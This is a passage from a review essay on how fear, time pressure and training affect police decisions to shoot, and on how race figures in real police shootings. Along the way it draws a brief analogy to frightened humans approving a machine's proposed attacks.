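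Nieuwenhuys and colleagues interpret their results as a bias towards shooting, or a lower criterion. The faster responses to armed suspects fit this, and so does another Dutch experiment, *Effects of threat on police officers shooting behavior* (2012). In it, a suspect approached officers with a knife that could give an electric shock in the threatening version. Officers fired sooner under threat. But when they only had to judge the suspect's distance, threat did not change their estimates, which were too short in both versions. They seem to have seen the suspect equally well in both versions and shot him on weaker grounds when he could hurt them.

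The officers probably also lost some sensitivity, since they decided sooner. In a pilot study, *Effects of anxiety on handgun shooting behavior of police officers*, seven officers faced an opponent who sometimes fired back with cartridges of coloured soap. Under this threat, they moved faster, aimed worse and blinked more, so their eyes were closed for more of the time. Seven officers are too few to establish much, but having their eyes closed for longer would directly reduce the evidence they could see.

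If fear affects someone overseeing a machine in the same way, people whose ship or base is under attack will approve more of the machine's proposed attacks, including the wrong ones. They would catch a smaller share of the machine's errors just when those errors could kill bystanders.

Much of this evidence comes from one research group. *Effects of stress and fatigue on police officer response and recall* (2016) cites four publications as examples of how threat impairs police shooting, and Nieuwenhuys is the first author of all four. Results from other groups are less consistent.

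### When either mistake is painful

In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (2024), Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues tested 79 male American soldiers in virtual reality. An animated soldier walked towards the participant, who had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether he was an enemy to shoot or a friend to let pass. In some rounds, the researchers blended the two patterns to make them harder to tell apart. A belt shocked the participant after every mistake in one session and only vibrated in the other.

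The soldiers decided slightly sooner under threat of shock and felt less sure of their decisions, but they did not shoot more friends. Their criterion did not change reliably. Their average sensitivity was higher with the shocks (1.4) than with the vibrations (1.1), though the difference could be chance (p = 0.064). Blending the patterns had a much larger effect. The soldiers shot 11% or 12% of friends with clear patterns, depending on the session, and 27% or 29% with blended patterns. Blending also lowered their criterion, meaning they were readier to shoot.

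One reason may be that the shocks were not very frightening. Each soldier tried stronger and stronger shocks beforehand until he no longer wanted to go higher, and the researchers normally used the setting one step below where he stopped. The soldiers reported no more anxiety in the shock session than in the other session, and their cortisol was no higher.

The rule for giving shocks may also have mattered. In the Dutch experiment, only armed suspects caused pain, whereas in the American one, a soldier got the same shock for shooting a friend as for sparing an enemy. Those two mistakes already counted equally, so adding the same shock to both gave soldiers a reason to be careful but didn't change the best threshold for shooting.

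*Does stop-signal training improve response inhibition and reduce shooting errors* (Rovers, 2019) describes an experiment by van Peer, Gladwin and Nieuwenhuys (2018) that partly fits this explanation. The threat of a loud noise made people respond faster and made it harder for them to stop a response they had begun, but they were no less accurate. In Rovers's version, which had 37 students after exclusions, the noise followed any kind of mistake. In the first session, the students were as good at stopping when the noise was loud as when it was quiet.

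This explanation can't be complete, because Cantelon and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the threat of shock made people more inclined to shoot, and some of these seem to have punished both kinds of error. A direct test would repeat the Dutch experiment with an extra session in which the cannon also fires at officers who shoot a surrendering suspect. If fear lowers the criterion for shooting by making it seem worse to fail to shoot an armed suspect, officers should shoot fewer surrendering people in that session than when only armed suspects can hurt them.

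### An apartment call in Canada

Baldwin and colleagues gave up some of this control to make their test more realistic. They sent 122 serving Canadian officers, one at a time, to a staged call in an apartment. Each call lasted about nine and a half minutes. A woman had reported that a man was drinking heavily and breaking the terms of his probation. A bystander opened the door, accused the man of assault and demanded that the officer remove him. The man sat at a table with a knife partly hidden on it. He picked up the knife, held it to his own throat and threatened to kill himself. The man eventually threw the knife on the floor, whatever the officer said.

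The man then drew a gun and started shooting. The officer shot back, the man pretended to be wounded, and the bystander quickly pulled out a phone and pointed it at the officer, saying they were filming. Each officer wore a vest that detected laser hits from the man's gun and triggered an electric shock from a belt. The officers had felt the lowest shock setting beforehand, and the experimenters had warned them that any hit would trigger the highest.

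Officers' heart rates rose from about 75 beats a minute at rest to an average peak of 150. The researchers counted two kinds of lethal-force error: shooting the man while he was threatening only himself with the knife, and shooting the bystander who had the phone. Nine officers made only the first error, twenty made only the second and five made both. In total, 34 officers (28%) made at least one error.

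Both errors are false alarms, but of different kinds. An officer who shot the bystander had mistaken a phone for a weapon. An officer who shot the man with the knife saw the knife correctly but misjudged whether it justified shooting, so better eyesight or a better camera would not have prevented the error.

The man with the gun opened fire on the officers, who shot back, and the researchers did not count failures to shoot. Without that count of misses, we cannot work out the officers' sensitivity or criterion. The study also had no calm version of the call for comparison, so the 28% may include mistakes that the same officers would have made without being afraid.

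The officers' mean performance score was 59%, averaged across three scoring schemes that police trainers applied to videos of the call. The figure makes their performance look worse than it was, because the schemes gave credit for more tasks than one officer could do alone. For example, an officer who stopped to treat the wounded man lost points for not securing the weapons.

Baldwin and colleagues then estimated the separate effects of training, service and stress. They ranked training on eight levels, from basic courses to the tactical team. Their stress index, an estimate of sympathetic nervous system activity based on heartbeat patterns, ranged from 2 to 25 in the most dangerous part of the call. In the last two columns of the table, a figure above 1 means higher odds of the error.

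| Change | Performance score | Odds of shooting the man with the knife | Odds of shooting the bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more level of training | +3.0 points | × 1.37 | × 0.92 |
| One more year of service | −0.4 points | × 1.12 | × 0.99 |
| One more point of stress | −0.6 points | × 1.25 | × 1.01 |

Officers with more training performed better overall, with average scores rising from 50% for those with the least training to 74% for the tactical team. But officers with more training or longer service were also more likely to shoot the suicidal man, even after allowing for stress. Baldwin and colleagues suspect that police training teaches officers to link any weapon with lethal force, and that experienced officers apply this rule too readily. Neither training, length of service nor stress made a reliable difference to whether officers shot the bystander.

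The unexpected result for training is uncertain because only 14 officers shot the man with the knife, which is very few for estimating three effects at once. Over the seven steps from the lowest training level to the highest, the estimate implies that the odds of shooting him become about nine times as high. The margin of error runs from 1.02 times to more than 80 times, so training might make this error much more common or hardly change it.

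The estimate for stress is somewhat firmer. Officers whose stress was one standard deviation higher (4.7 points) had nearly three times the odds of shooting the suicidal man, with a margin of error from about 1.4 to 5.8 times. But the researchers measured stress from when the officer noticed the knife until the officer touched the man, a period that includes any shot at him. Shooting somebody is stressful, so part of the relationship may exist because shooting raised the officers' stress. Stress may have had no visible effect on the bystander error because nearly everyone had just come under fire, leaving few calm officers to compare with the frightened ones.

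More training did not make officers calmer. Officers with longer service had lower heart rates during the call but were more likely to shoot the suicidal man, so a lower heart rate apparently does not guarantee a good decision.

*Effects of threat, trait anxiety and state anxiety on police officers' actions* (Renden, Landman and colleagues, 2017) separated the danger in a situation from the fear an officer felt. During a simulated arrest, the action officers chose to control the suspect depended on the level of threat, not on their anxiety. But more anxious officers communicated worse and used less proportionate force. This too is a correlation, and officers may have become anxious because they were struggling with the arrest.

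### Stress that went with better decisions

In *Stress‐induced cortisol facilitates threat‐related decision making among police officers*, Akinola and Mendes (2012) found the opposite relationship. They tested 81 male officers in Massachusetts and analysed results from 73. Each officer first played a supervisor dealing with an angry citizen, in front of two expressionless judges. He then did the first-person shooter task, with a time limit of 850 milliseconds, while the judges kept watching. Average cortisol rose from 0.19 to 0.33 micrograms per decilitre.

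Officers whose cortisol rose more held fire on fewer armed men (r = −0.25) and shot about as many unarmed men as other officers did. A greater readiness to shoot (a lower criterion) would have led them to shoot more unarmed men too, so this looks more like a better ability to tell armed men from unarmed ones (higher sensitivity). In the signal detection analysis, however, larger cortisol rises went with higher sensitivity only for Black targets, and that result was barely statistically significant.

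The result is interesting but slight, since a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the differences between officers. Each officer saw only ten men of each type and made, on average, about one error or fewer per type. Akinola and Mendes also left out officers who ran out of time in every round or got fewer than five answers right for any type of target. Stress may have affected these officers most. The angry citizen was a Black actor who complained of racist abuse by another officer, which could have changed how officers treated Black targets afterwards.

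No group played the game without the stressful interview, so the experiment cannot show that stress improved anyone's decisions. Officers who cared more about doing well may have been both more anxious in front of the judges and more attentive during the game. The interview also threatened only the officers' reputations and put them in no physical danger.

Simpler tasks provide better evidence that threat can help. Cantelon and colleagues cite several experiments in which people responded to frequent signals but had to hold back at a rare one. People were better at holding back when they might receive a shock at any moment, whatever they did. Fear may therefore make people more cautious when shooting cannot prevent the danger, even though fear of a particular armed man makes them quicker to shoot him.

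An officer who freezes for a moment may be preparing to act, though being ready to shoot quickly does not help if the other person is holding a phone. *Freeze for action* describes an experiment by Gladwin and colleagues in which people waited to see whether an opponent would draw a gun or a phone. Under threat of shock, their hearts slowed and their bodies swayed less, especially when they had a gun and could respond. In a follow-up, people with more activity in a midbrain area involved in freezing responded faster afterwards.

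### From plastic bullets to mortal danger

The Canadian scenario seems to have come close to real police work in its physical effects. Heart rate peaked at 150 beats a minute, which Baldwin and colleagues compare with about 146 in earlier research on officers who drew their guns to arrest someone. But heart rate is a poor measure of fear. It also rises with movement, and it did not predict performance in the scenario. Threat can also raise or lower it. In the experiments in *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, people's heart rates rose once they shot, and more so under threat of shock, whereas Gladwin's participants had slower heart rates while they waited.

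Officers' own reports are not a much better measure. In the Canadian scenario, 88% said they had experienced tunnel vision, slightly more than in the survey of officers after real shootings, but the 88% includes the quarter of officers who ticked "very little". Neither these reports nor heart rate showed which officers would perform badly.

The cannon experiment is good evidence that the threat of pain makes officers more likely to shoot, but it does not show how large the effect would be in a real confrontation. The threat of a plastic bullet raised wrongful shots from 12% to 18%. A real bullet could raise them further, because fear of death is stronger than fear of pain. The Dutch officers were also less anxious by temperament than the general population, so the experiment may understate the effect on others. But the officers knew that they would not die, kill anyone, lose their jobs or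 go to prison. In a real confrontation, the fear of killing someone wrongly and being punished for it could offset some of the pressure to shoot that comes from the risk of death.

Some officers in real danger wait too long to shoot. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* cites research on Norwegian officers, who tended to hold their fire in real confrontations until a threat became an attack. The Canadian force that Baldwin and colleagues tested had more than 16,000 officers and averaged 21 shootings a year, and fewer than 1% of the incidents in which officers drew or pointed a gun ended in a shooting. The scenario's 28% error rate is therefore not an estimate of how often officers make errors on patrol. The researchers made the scenario unusually hard, with a lone officer and no backup.

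Research on officers whose lives were actually in danger is scarce. In *'Gun! Gun! Gun!'*, Harris, Eccles and colleagues (2016) asked skilled officers to recall their thoughts and feelings during such events. The officers' fear was real, but researchers cannot rerun the events without the fear to see whether the officers would have made the same decisions.

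## Errors and race in real police shootings

Records of real shootings cover decisions that officers made while their lives were at risk, which no experiment can offer. But departments seldom keep comparable records of encounters in which an officer felt threatened and held fire. Without data on the armed and unarmed people whom officers met and did not shoot at, researchers cannot calculate a false-alarm rate, a sensitivity or a response criterion. They can still count how often bullets struck, how many of the people fired at were unarmed, and what race those people were.

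### Accuracy of fire

Police researchers use "hit rate" to mean the share of bullets that strike the intended target, which differs from its meaning in signal detection theory. Baldwin and colleagues cite average hit rates of 14% to 38% in real shootings, from studies by Morrison and Vila (1998), Morrison and Garner (2011) and Donner and Popovich (2018). The rate is almost 90% in annual qualification tests on the range, according to Anderson and Plecas (2000) and Brown and colleagues (2021).

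Donner and Popovich's *Hitting (or missing) the mark* covers Dallas shootings between 2003 and 2017 in which one officer fired at one suspect. A blog summary, *Field Shooting Accuracy Study*, gives a hit rate of 35% for the 134 shootings where the researchers could count the bullets. In nearly half of the 149 total shootings, the officer missed completely.

Philadelphia's hit rate was lower, at 18%, according to *An Assessment of Deadly Force in the Philadelphia Police Department* (2015), a report by the US Justice Department's COPS Office on 364 shootings from 2007 to 2013. Officers fired 6.7 shots on average, which at 18% a shot gives roughly a three-in-four chance of hitting somebody at least once. They actually wounded or killed 70% of suspects.

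Fear probably explains part of the gap in accuracy between street and range, since the Dutch officers also shot less accurately when the cannon could hit them. But suspects, unlike targets on a range, can also run away. About a third of the Philadelphia shootings involved a foot chase, and nearly half took place between 8 p.m. and midnight. Accuracy also fell as officers fired more shots, and those who fired only once hit the suspect more than half the time.

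Hit rates measure how well officers carry out a decision to shoot, not whether the decision was right. An officer who shoots a man holding a phone has hit the target but made the wrong decision. A person who approves a machine's attack does not aim the weapon, so the errors that matter for oversight are wrong decisions, not missed shots.

### Misread objects and movements

The Philadelphia review is unusually useful for studying wrong decisions to shoot because it counts everyone officers fired at, including those they missed. It uses the term "threat perception failure" for a shooting in which the officer mistook a harmless object, such as a phone, or a harmless movement, such as a tug at the waistband, for a threat. The table covers the 356 suspects whose race and weapon, if any, the reviewers could establish.

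| Suspect's race | People fired at | Unarmed | Object or movement misread | Misreadings as a share of people fired at | Misreadings as a share of unarmed people fired at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 285 | 45 | 25 | 8.8% | 56% |
| Hispanic | 34 | 5 | 2 | 5.9% | 40% |
| White | 32 | 8 | 1 | 3.1% | 13% |
| Asian | 5 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 100% |
| All | 356 | 59 | 29 | 8.1% | 49% |

Of the other 30 unarmed people, 20 were in a physical struggle with the officer, six had toy or fake guns, three were accomplices of armed suspects, and one was the victim of an accidental shot. Mistaking a toy gun for a real one is also an error of perception, though a more understandable one. Adding those six cases brings the number of such errors to 35, about one in ten of the people officers fired at.

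Officers seem to have misread Black suspects more often than White ones, but the numbers are too small to be sure. If officers had misread White suspects at the same rate as Black suspects, we would expect about three cases among the 32 White suspects, and chance would produce one or none about a fifth of the time. The COPS Office found no statistically significant racial difference in these errors.

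Misreadings were not more common among White officers. When the suspect was Black, they accounted for 6.8% of shootings by White officers, 11.4% of those by Black officers and 16.7% of those by Hispanic officers. These differences could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that White officers' hostility is the main cause.

White suspects in Philadelphia were more likely than Black suspects to be unarmed (25% against 16%), mostly because of physical struggles. Nationally, however, Black people whom police killed in 2015 were more than twice as likely as White people to have been unarmed, according to *A Bird's Eye View of Civilians Killed by Police in 2015*.

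Even a large, well-measured difference of this kind would not prove that officers treat the groups differently. The imaginary officer A from the first section shoots 84% of armed people and 16% of unarmed ones. If half the people officer A meets in one group are armed, 16% of the people A shoots in that group will be unarmed. If only a fifth are armed in another group, the figure rises to 43%, although the officer's sensitivity and criterion are the same for both.

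The figures also depend on what a department counts. The 364 Philadelphia shootings involved 382 suspects, and there were 540 instances of an officer firing, counting each officer once per shooting. According to an Ohio State University guide to measuring disparities in police data (2026), comparisons between agencies can be misleading when their definitions and units differ.

### The benchmark problem

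Black people made up 80% of the suspects in the Philadelphia shootings and White people 9%. The city's population was about 44% Black and 36% White, according to KPBS (2015). Per resident, police therefore fired at Black people about seven times as often as at White people. But shootings were more common in districts with more gun violence, where officers have more dangerous encounters.

Researchers turn counts of shootings into rates by dividing them by a benchmark, such as the number of residents or police stops, and the choice of benchmark can determine the result. Suppose that police in an imaginary city shoot 30 Black and 30 White people in a year. The city has three times as many White residents as Black residents, but police stop the same number of each. The shooting rate per resident is then three times as high for Black people as for White people, while the rate per stop is the same.

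| Benchmark | Black | White | Shootings of Black people | Shootings of White people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 200,000 | 600,000 | 15 per 100,000 | 5 per 100,000 | 3.0 |
| All police stops | 30,000 | 30,000 | 1 per 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Stops police would make whatever the person's race | 20,000 | 30,000 | 1.5 per 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 | 1.5 |

Dividing shootings by stops removes the disparity, but the bottom row shows why that may be a mistake. Suppose police made 10,000 of the stops only because the person was Black, and that none of these people posed a danger or was shot. These stops still add to the Black total and so lower the rate of shootings per stop. Without them, Black people are 1.5 times as likely to be shot per stop.

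In American data, the disparity does not disappear when researchers divide by stops. Tregle, Nix and Alpert (2018), in *Disparity Does Not Mean Bias*, compared fatal shootings from 2015 to 2017 with seven benchmarks. In 2015 police killed 259 Black and 497 White people, which gives these ratios:

| Benchmark | Black rate divided by White rate, 2015 |
|---|---|
| Population | 3.0 |
| All contacts that police initiated | 3.4 |
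| Traffic stops | 3.7 |
| Street stops | 2.5 |
| All arrests | 1.4 |
| Arrests for violent crime | 0.9 |
| Arrests for weapons offences | 0.8 |

The ratio falls below one only for arrests for violent crime or weapons offences. Tregle and colleagues think population is a poor benchmark, because most residents never come near a shooting, but they also see problems with arrests. Many fatal shootings begin with traffic stops, domestic disturbances or calls about people with mental illness. Arrest figures also reflect officers' earlier decisions about whom to stop and search, which may be biased. There is no national benchmark for the most disputed shootings, those of people who posed no immediate threat, because nobody counts how often officers meet such people.

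### A retracted paper

In 2019 David Johnson and Joseph Cesario, who had both worked on the dispatch experiment described earlier, tried with colleagues to avoid having to choose a benchmark. The team spent more than 1,800 hours identifying the officers in fatal shootings from 2015. They found no relationship between an officer's race and the race of the person killed, after allowing for county demographics and crime. Their paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* went further and reported "no evidence of anti-Black or anti-Hispanic disparities across shootings", as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Authors of study on race and police killings ask for its retraction* (2020).

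Their data could not support that. They showed how likely a person was to be Black, given that police had shot them, whereas a claim about disparity concerns how likely police are to shoot a person, given that the person is Black. The two are related by

P(shot | Black) / P(shot | White) = P(Black | shot) / P(White | shot) × (White people met) / (Black people met).

For the 2015 deaths, the first fraction on the right is 259/497, or 0.52. If police had met equal numbers of Black and White people, Black people would have been about half as likely as White people to be shot. The survey that Tregle and colleagues used suggests police initiated 6.5 times as many contacts with White people, which would make Black people 3.4 times as likely to be shot per contact. The political scientists Knox and Mummolo pointed out that the paper's conclusion relied on the unstated assumption that police met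 equal numbers of each. The comparison between officers also leaves out how many people of each race the officers met. White officers could be more likely than Black officers to shoot the Black people they met, yet shoot the same racial mix of people, if they met fewer Black people.

Johnson and Cesario first corrected the paper and then, in July 2020, asked the journal to retract it. In *Statement on the retraction of “Officer characteristics and racial disparities”* (2020), they stood by the data and the analysis of who was shot. They said they had been careless about what followed from the analysis, and that commentators kept using the paper to claim that Black and White Americans were equally likely to be shot. They later amended the statement because people had misread their reasons as political, according to Retraction Watch's *Retraction of paper on police killings and race* (2020).

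The retraction does not settle the wider question. Cesario and Johnson also cite research that found the racial disparity disappears, after adjusting for violent crime, in the 90% to 95% of fatal shootings where the person was an immediate threat. They accept that there is some evidence of racial bias in the remaining shootings, which are the most like false alarms.

### Selection into the data

*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force* (Fryer, 2016) is the best-known study to find no bias against Black people in police shootings. Roland Fryer, a Harvard economist, first examined about five million stops in New York between 2003 and 2013. Officers were more than 50% more likely to use some force, such as grabbing or pushing, on Black and Hispanic people than on White people. After he controlled for 125 features of the person and the encounter, the odds were still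 18% higher for Black people and 12% higher for Hispanic people. A difference remained even among people whom officers recorded as compliant, found carrying nothing illegal and did not arrest.

For shootings, Fryer used Houston records to compare people whom officers had fired at with a random sample of people arrested for offences in which deadly force might have been justified, ranging from attempted murder of an officer to evading arrest. Black suspects were 27% less likely to be fired at than suspects who were neither Black nor Hispanic, but the estimate was imprecise and the difference could be due to chance. Fryer's explanation is that some officers like to discriminate but hold back when they could face serious consequences, as they could after a shooting.

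He listed several weaknesses himself, including that the departments had volunteered their data and that officers had written the reports. In one killing he mentions, police reported that a Chicago teenager, Laquan McDonald, had lunged at an officer with a knife, but video showed McDonald walking away.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) raise a deeper objection in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*. If officers stop Black people on weaker grounds, the Black people in the records will be less dangerous on average than the White people. Equal rates of force would then conceal discrimination, as in the bottom row of the imaginary city's table. Controlling for more details of each stop does not generally solve this, because the data omit the people whom officers did not stop.

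Knox and colleagues reanalysed the New York records and estimated that 39% of the force used on Black and Hispanic people was discriminatory, compared with 10% in an analysis that ignored biased stops. The estimates depend on the share of stops that were themselves discriminatory, which the researchers put at about a third. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo later published a correction about this setting, *Corrigendum*, so the exact percentages deserve caution. *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* defends the argument against objections from Fryer and from Gelman.

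Knox and colleagues explain in a summary of their article that the reanalysis covered only non-lethal force. The same problem could distort the Houston result, depending on which arrests Fryer used for comparison. Officers have little choice about arresting somebody who tried to kill a colleague, but much more choice about arresting somebody for interfering. If they are more likely to make these discretionary arrests when the person is Black, the comparison group will contain more Black people whom no officer had any reason to shoot.

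*Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force* (Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst, 2025) tries to measure this selection instead of assuming its size. The economists identified the officers in Chicago and Seattle who made the most arrests for a given assignment. They assumed that these officers would arrest anyone another officer would, so their arrests would show the racial mix of everyone at risk of arrest. Black people made up 56% of actual arrests but about 49% of this larger group, so other people in the group were about 75% as likely to be arrested as Black people.

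Officers used force in 2.3% of arrests of people who were not Black and 2.85% of arrests of Black people, a gap of 0.55 percentage points. People who were not Black had a lower chance of arrest. To allow for this, we multiply their 2.3% by 0.75, which gives about 1.7% and doubles the gap to 1.1 points. About 70% of that gap remained after accounting for age, sex and type of offence. Goncalves and colleagues applied a similar correction to Fryer's results for shootings. It removed the apparent leniency towards Black suspects but did not produce a gap in the other direction. That calculation uses an estimate of selection into arrest from two other cities, and the method cannot detect a bias in arrests that the most active officers share with other officers.

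### Emergency calls and simulators

Another way to deal with selection is to study encounters that officers did not choose. Hoekstra and Sloan (2022) used emergency calls in two American cities where officers had no say in which calls they answered. For calls from the same area at the same time, the race of the officer who arrived was close to random. White officers increased both their overall use of force and their use of guns more than minority officers did when calls came from neighbourhoods with more minority residents. This is good evidence that the officer's race matters, but because the design compares officers with one another, it would not detect a bias that White and minority officers share.

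In a simulator, researchers decide whom the officer meets. James and colleagues tested officers with life-size video scenarios and guns adapted for the simulator, which is much closer to police work than pressing a button in response to a photograph. Tregle and colleagues report that officers in Spokane, Washington, were more hesitant to shoot Black suspects than White ones, even though a word-and-picture test showed that they associated Black people with weapons. The officers took longer to shoot armed Black suspects than armed White ones, and were less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed White ones. These results suggest a higher response criterion for Black suspects, the reverse of the usual shooter bias.

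James and colleagues suggest that officers took more care because they worried about the social and legal consequences of shooting a Black person. This resembles Fryer's explanation for Houston. The officers also knew that researchers were watching them, which could have made them more careful in the simulator without changing how they act on patrol. Race may also have counted for less because a moving, speaking suspect provides so much other information. Greater care would take time and attention, which an officer under fire may not have, so the simulator results are weak evidence about the most frightening encounters.

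Findings on police shootings conflict partly because researchers have asked different questions. Police kill Black Americans at a much higher rate than White Americans, partly because of decisions about where to patrol and whom to stop. It remains unsettled whether, during an encounter, officers need less evidence of a threat to shoot a Black person than a White person. The evidence of discrimination is considerably stronger for less severe uses of force.

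### Fear and haste in the field

Real shootings show that trained officers make serious errors of perception in danger. In Philadelphia, only 49 of the 382 suspects fired at officers, so most decisions rested on a prediction of what the suspect was about to do. But the records cannot show how many of the 29 misreadings happened because the officer was afraid. A hand moving towards a waistband gives an officer both a reason to be afraid and less than a second to respond, so the effects of fear and time pressure are hard to separate. The records also lack a calm version of the encounter for comparison, which the Dutch experiment had.

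Officers' accounts do little to separate the effects of fear from those of time pressure. Philadelphia's internal investigators did not interview most officers until at least three months after the shooting. The department's rules allowed deadly force only against an imminent danger of death or serious injury, which gave officers a reason to stress how threatened and hurried they had been. For *Police Responses to Officer-Involved Shootings*, Klinger (2001) interviewed 80 officers about 113 shootings, but the officer had fired in every case. *Officer Risk Factors Associated with Police Shootings* (2016) compares New York officers who fired with others at the same scene who did not. Because both groups faced much the same danger and time pressure, the comparison can show which officers are more likely to shoot but reveals little about how fear or haste affected them.

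Better evidence might come from encounters in which officers drew their guns, including those that ended without a shot. Researchers could use video to see how long each officer had to decide and whether the officer was behind cover. An officer behind cover may have as little time as one in the open, but is in less danger. Tregle and colleagues describe a Dallas study that compared 207 shootings with 1,702 incidents in which officers drew their guns and did not fire. But the department did not require a report when drawing a gun was normal practice, as in building searches, so many decisions not to fire went unrecorded.

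## Training that reduces errors or gives officers more time

Training might reduce wrongful shootings by teaching officers to decide well while afraid and hurried, or to handle encounters so that they have less to fear and more time to look. Armed forces also train people for stress, as the US Navy did after the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988. Researchers have mostly tested practice under fear in studies of a few dozen officers each, on firing ranges and in simulators. Trials of slower, more careful policing have covered thousands of officers at work, but police shoot people so rarely that those trials mainly measured lesser kinds of force.

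### Practice under fire

*Facing the fear*, a review of how musicians could learn to perform under pressure, describes an early Dutch test of training with an opponent who shoots back. Oudejans gave 17 officers three one-hour sessions of pistol practice. One group faced an opponent who fired cartridges of coloured soap, which hurt, and the other shot at cardboard targets. Before training, both groups shot worse at an opponent who might fire back than at cardboard. After training, only the group that had practised on cardboard still shot worse at the opponent.

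In *Training with anxiety*, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011) had some of 27 officers practise shooting against an opponent who shot back, while the rest practised without that threat. Before training, being shot at made both groups less accurate. After training, it no longer reduced accuracy among the officers who had practised under fire, but it affected the others as badly as before. The benefit was still there four months later.

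This small amount of training produced a lasting improvement in accuracy, but not in decisions about whether to shoot. Pressure also seems to affect aim more than judgment. *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* cites a meta-analysis in which pressure reduced shooting accuracy by 14.8% and only slightly raised the chance of a wrong decision.

Nieuwenhuys and colleagues later tested whether practice also improves the decision to shoot. In this 2015 trial, as summarised by Li and Cui, 57 officers took the video test with the air cannon before and after three weeks of practice. Two groups practised on videos, one with the threat of being hit and one without. A third practised in live exercises under threat, and ten officers served as controls. On average, officers wrongly shot 9.7% of the time under low threat and 16.5% under high threat, and the gap was as large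 after practice as before.

The groups had only 10 to 18 officers each, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. But wrongful shots again came about 80 milliseconds sooner than correct ones. This fits the earlier sign that officers start to fire too early, a problem that a steadier hand does not correct.

Officers in specialist units cope better with danger. Li and Cui describe a Dutch comparison in which arrest-team officers became hardly more anxious under fire and hit with 81% of their shots, against 54% for ordinary officers. In a Canadian comparison, novices shot a man holding a phone 62% of the time, and elite officers shot him 18% of the time. However, specialist units choose people who are already calm and skilled, so training may explain only part of the difference. In the Canadian apartment scenario, Baldwin and colleagues found that officers with more training were more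 likely to shoot the suicidal man.

### Heart-rate biofeedback

A person's heart speeds up slightly when they breathe in and slows when they breathe out. Slow breathing makes this swing larger, a sign that the calming, parasympathetic part of the nervous system is active. In heart-rate variability biofeedback, people watch the swing on a screen and learn to breathe in a way that enlarges it. *The International Performance, Resilience and Efficiency Program Protocol* describes a Toronto group's version for police. The program fits about 24 hours of training and practice into two or three days and combines the breathing with realistic scenarios. Police colleges in North America and Europe use it.

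The Toronto group tested the training on 57 officers. Afterwards, the officers made fewer lethal-force errors in scenarios, and the improvement lasted for 12 months. By 18 months, errors had begun to return.

This is one of the few trials to measure the right outcome over a long period, but the design was weak. Only nine officers made an error in the first test. Even if the true error rate had stayed the same, that number could have varied by chance between about 4 and 14 in later tests. The scenarios also differed between tests, so a later one may have been easier. Without a control group, we can't tell how much officers would have improved just by repeating scenarios. Errors may have returned at 18 months because the training wore off or because the last scenario was harder.

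Newer trials have control groups but provide less evidence about decisions. *Heart rate variability in police research*, a review from November 2026, lists a randomised trial of biofeedback in virtual reality with 109 Dutch police trainers. The trainers learned to regulate their heart rhythm and could still do so during a shooting task. In *A novel integrated training program for police pistol use*, Liang, Ji and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 80 Chinese cadets to slow breathing, mindfulness, both or neither. All three kinds of training lowered heart rate, but the shooting tests measured marksmanship rather than decisions. Calming the body is useful only if it also improves decisions, and in the Canadian scenario heart rate did not predict how well officers performed.

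### Learning to hold back or where to look

If officers start to fire too early, it might help to train their response inhibition, the ability to stop an action they have begun. Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015), in *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*, linked this ability to how often people shot civilians in a shooting game. They then gave one group three one-hour sessions of practice at stopping, and another group practice at finding objects in a display. Only the group that practised stopping shot fewer civilians afterwards, but nobody in either group faced any threat.

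Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?*, tested the idea at a firing range. Trained officers did shooting tasks before and after cognitive training, using their own service weapons and live ammunition. Hamilton and colleagues concluded that such training can make armed professionals safer and more effective. Earlier results had been criticized for coming from untrained people with toy guns, and this trial avoids that problem. But because the officers used live ammunition, they could not face an opponent who shot back, so the trial could not test whether the training still helps when officers are afraid.

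Rovers did test the training under a mild threat, the loud noise described earlier, and could not reproduce the benefit. Students played a computer game for 22 minutes a day over six days. One group had to press a key when a football appeared but stop if it changed colour. The control group responded to some numbers and ignored others. Both groups became better at stopping and made fewer shooting errors, and neither improved more than the other. If Rovers had tested only the football group, the training would have appeared to work, and the Toronto study has this same problem.

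The control group in Rovers's experiment began with only 13 students, and the number game also involved holding back, so both games may have helped a little. But *No training effects of top-down controlled response inhibition*, a later Dutch study, also found no benefit from practising the stopping task. The paper suggests that earlier studies may have found a benefit because people practised and took the test with the same signals, so they could have learned to stop for a particular signal without getting better at stopping in general. That would be little use to an officer, who cannot know beforehand what the sign to stop will look like. Distraction can also undo gains from practice. In the shooter task, it brought back the racial bias that practice had removed from students' decisions.

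Another kind of training teaches officers where to look. For *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, Heusler and Sutter gave some German cadets a 90-minute session on watching a suspect's hands and hips, and gave others ordinary firearms practice of the same length. They analysed results from 60 cadets, who had to decide whether to fire live rounds at life-size videos of a man drawing either a pistol or something harmless, such as a passport. Gaze training reduced failures to shoot when the man drew a pistol, but had no clear effect on mistaken shots when he drew a harmless object.

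*Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios* (Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück, 2024) repeated the approach with 52 cadets. The trained cadets became faster, but no cadet in either group shot an unarmed man even before training, so there were no such errors to reduce. According to Li and Cui, the same was true of the 45 experienced officers in *When failure is not an option*. The contrast with the cannon experiments is large. In Heusler and Sutter's videos, the man stood in view for 10 seconds or more before reaching for anything, and nobody could hurt the cadets. Police seem to rarely shoot someone by mistake when they have time to watch him and no reason to fear him.

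### How distance and cover buy time

In the reaction-time experiment described earlier, suspects could raise a gun and fire slightly before officers who were already aiming could respond. Faster reactions therefore cannot give officers much more time, and they can gain it only by changing what happens beforehand.

Distance helps most against someone with a knife. In the Dutch experiment, officers needed half a second to recognise the weapon and fire when the cannon was off. An attacker running at five metres a second would cover 2.5 metres in that time.

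| Distance | Time until the attacker arrives | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|
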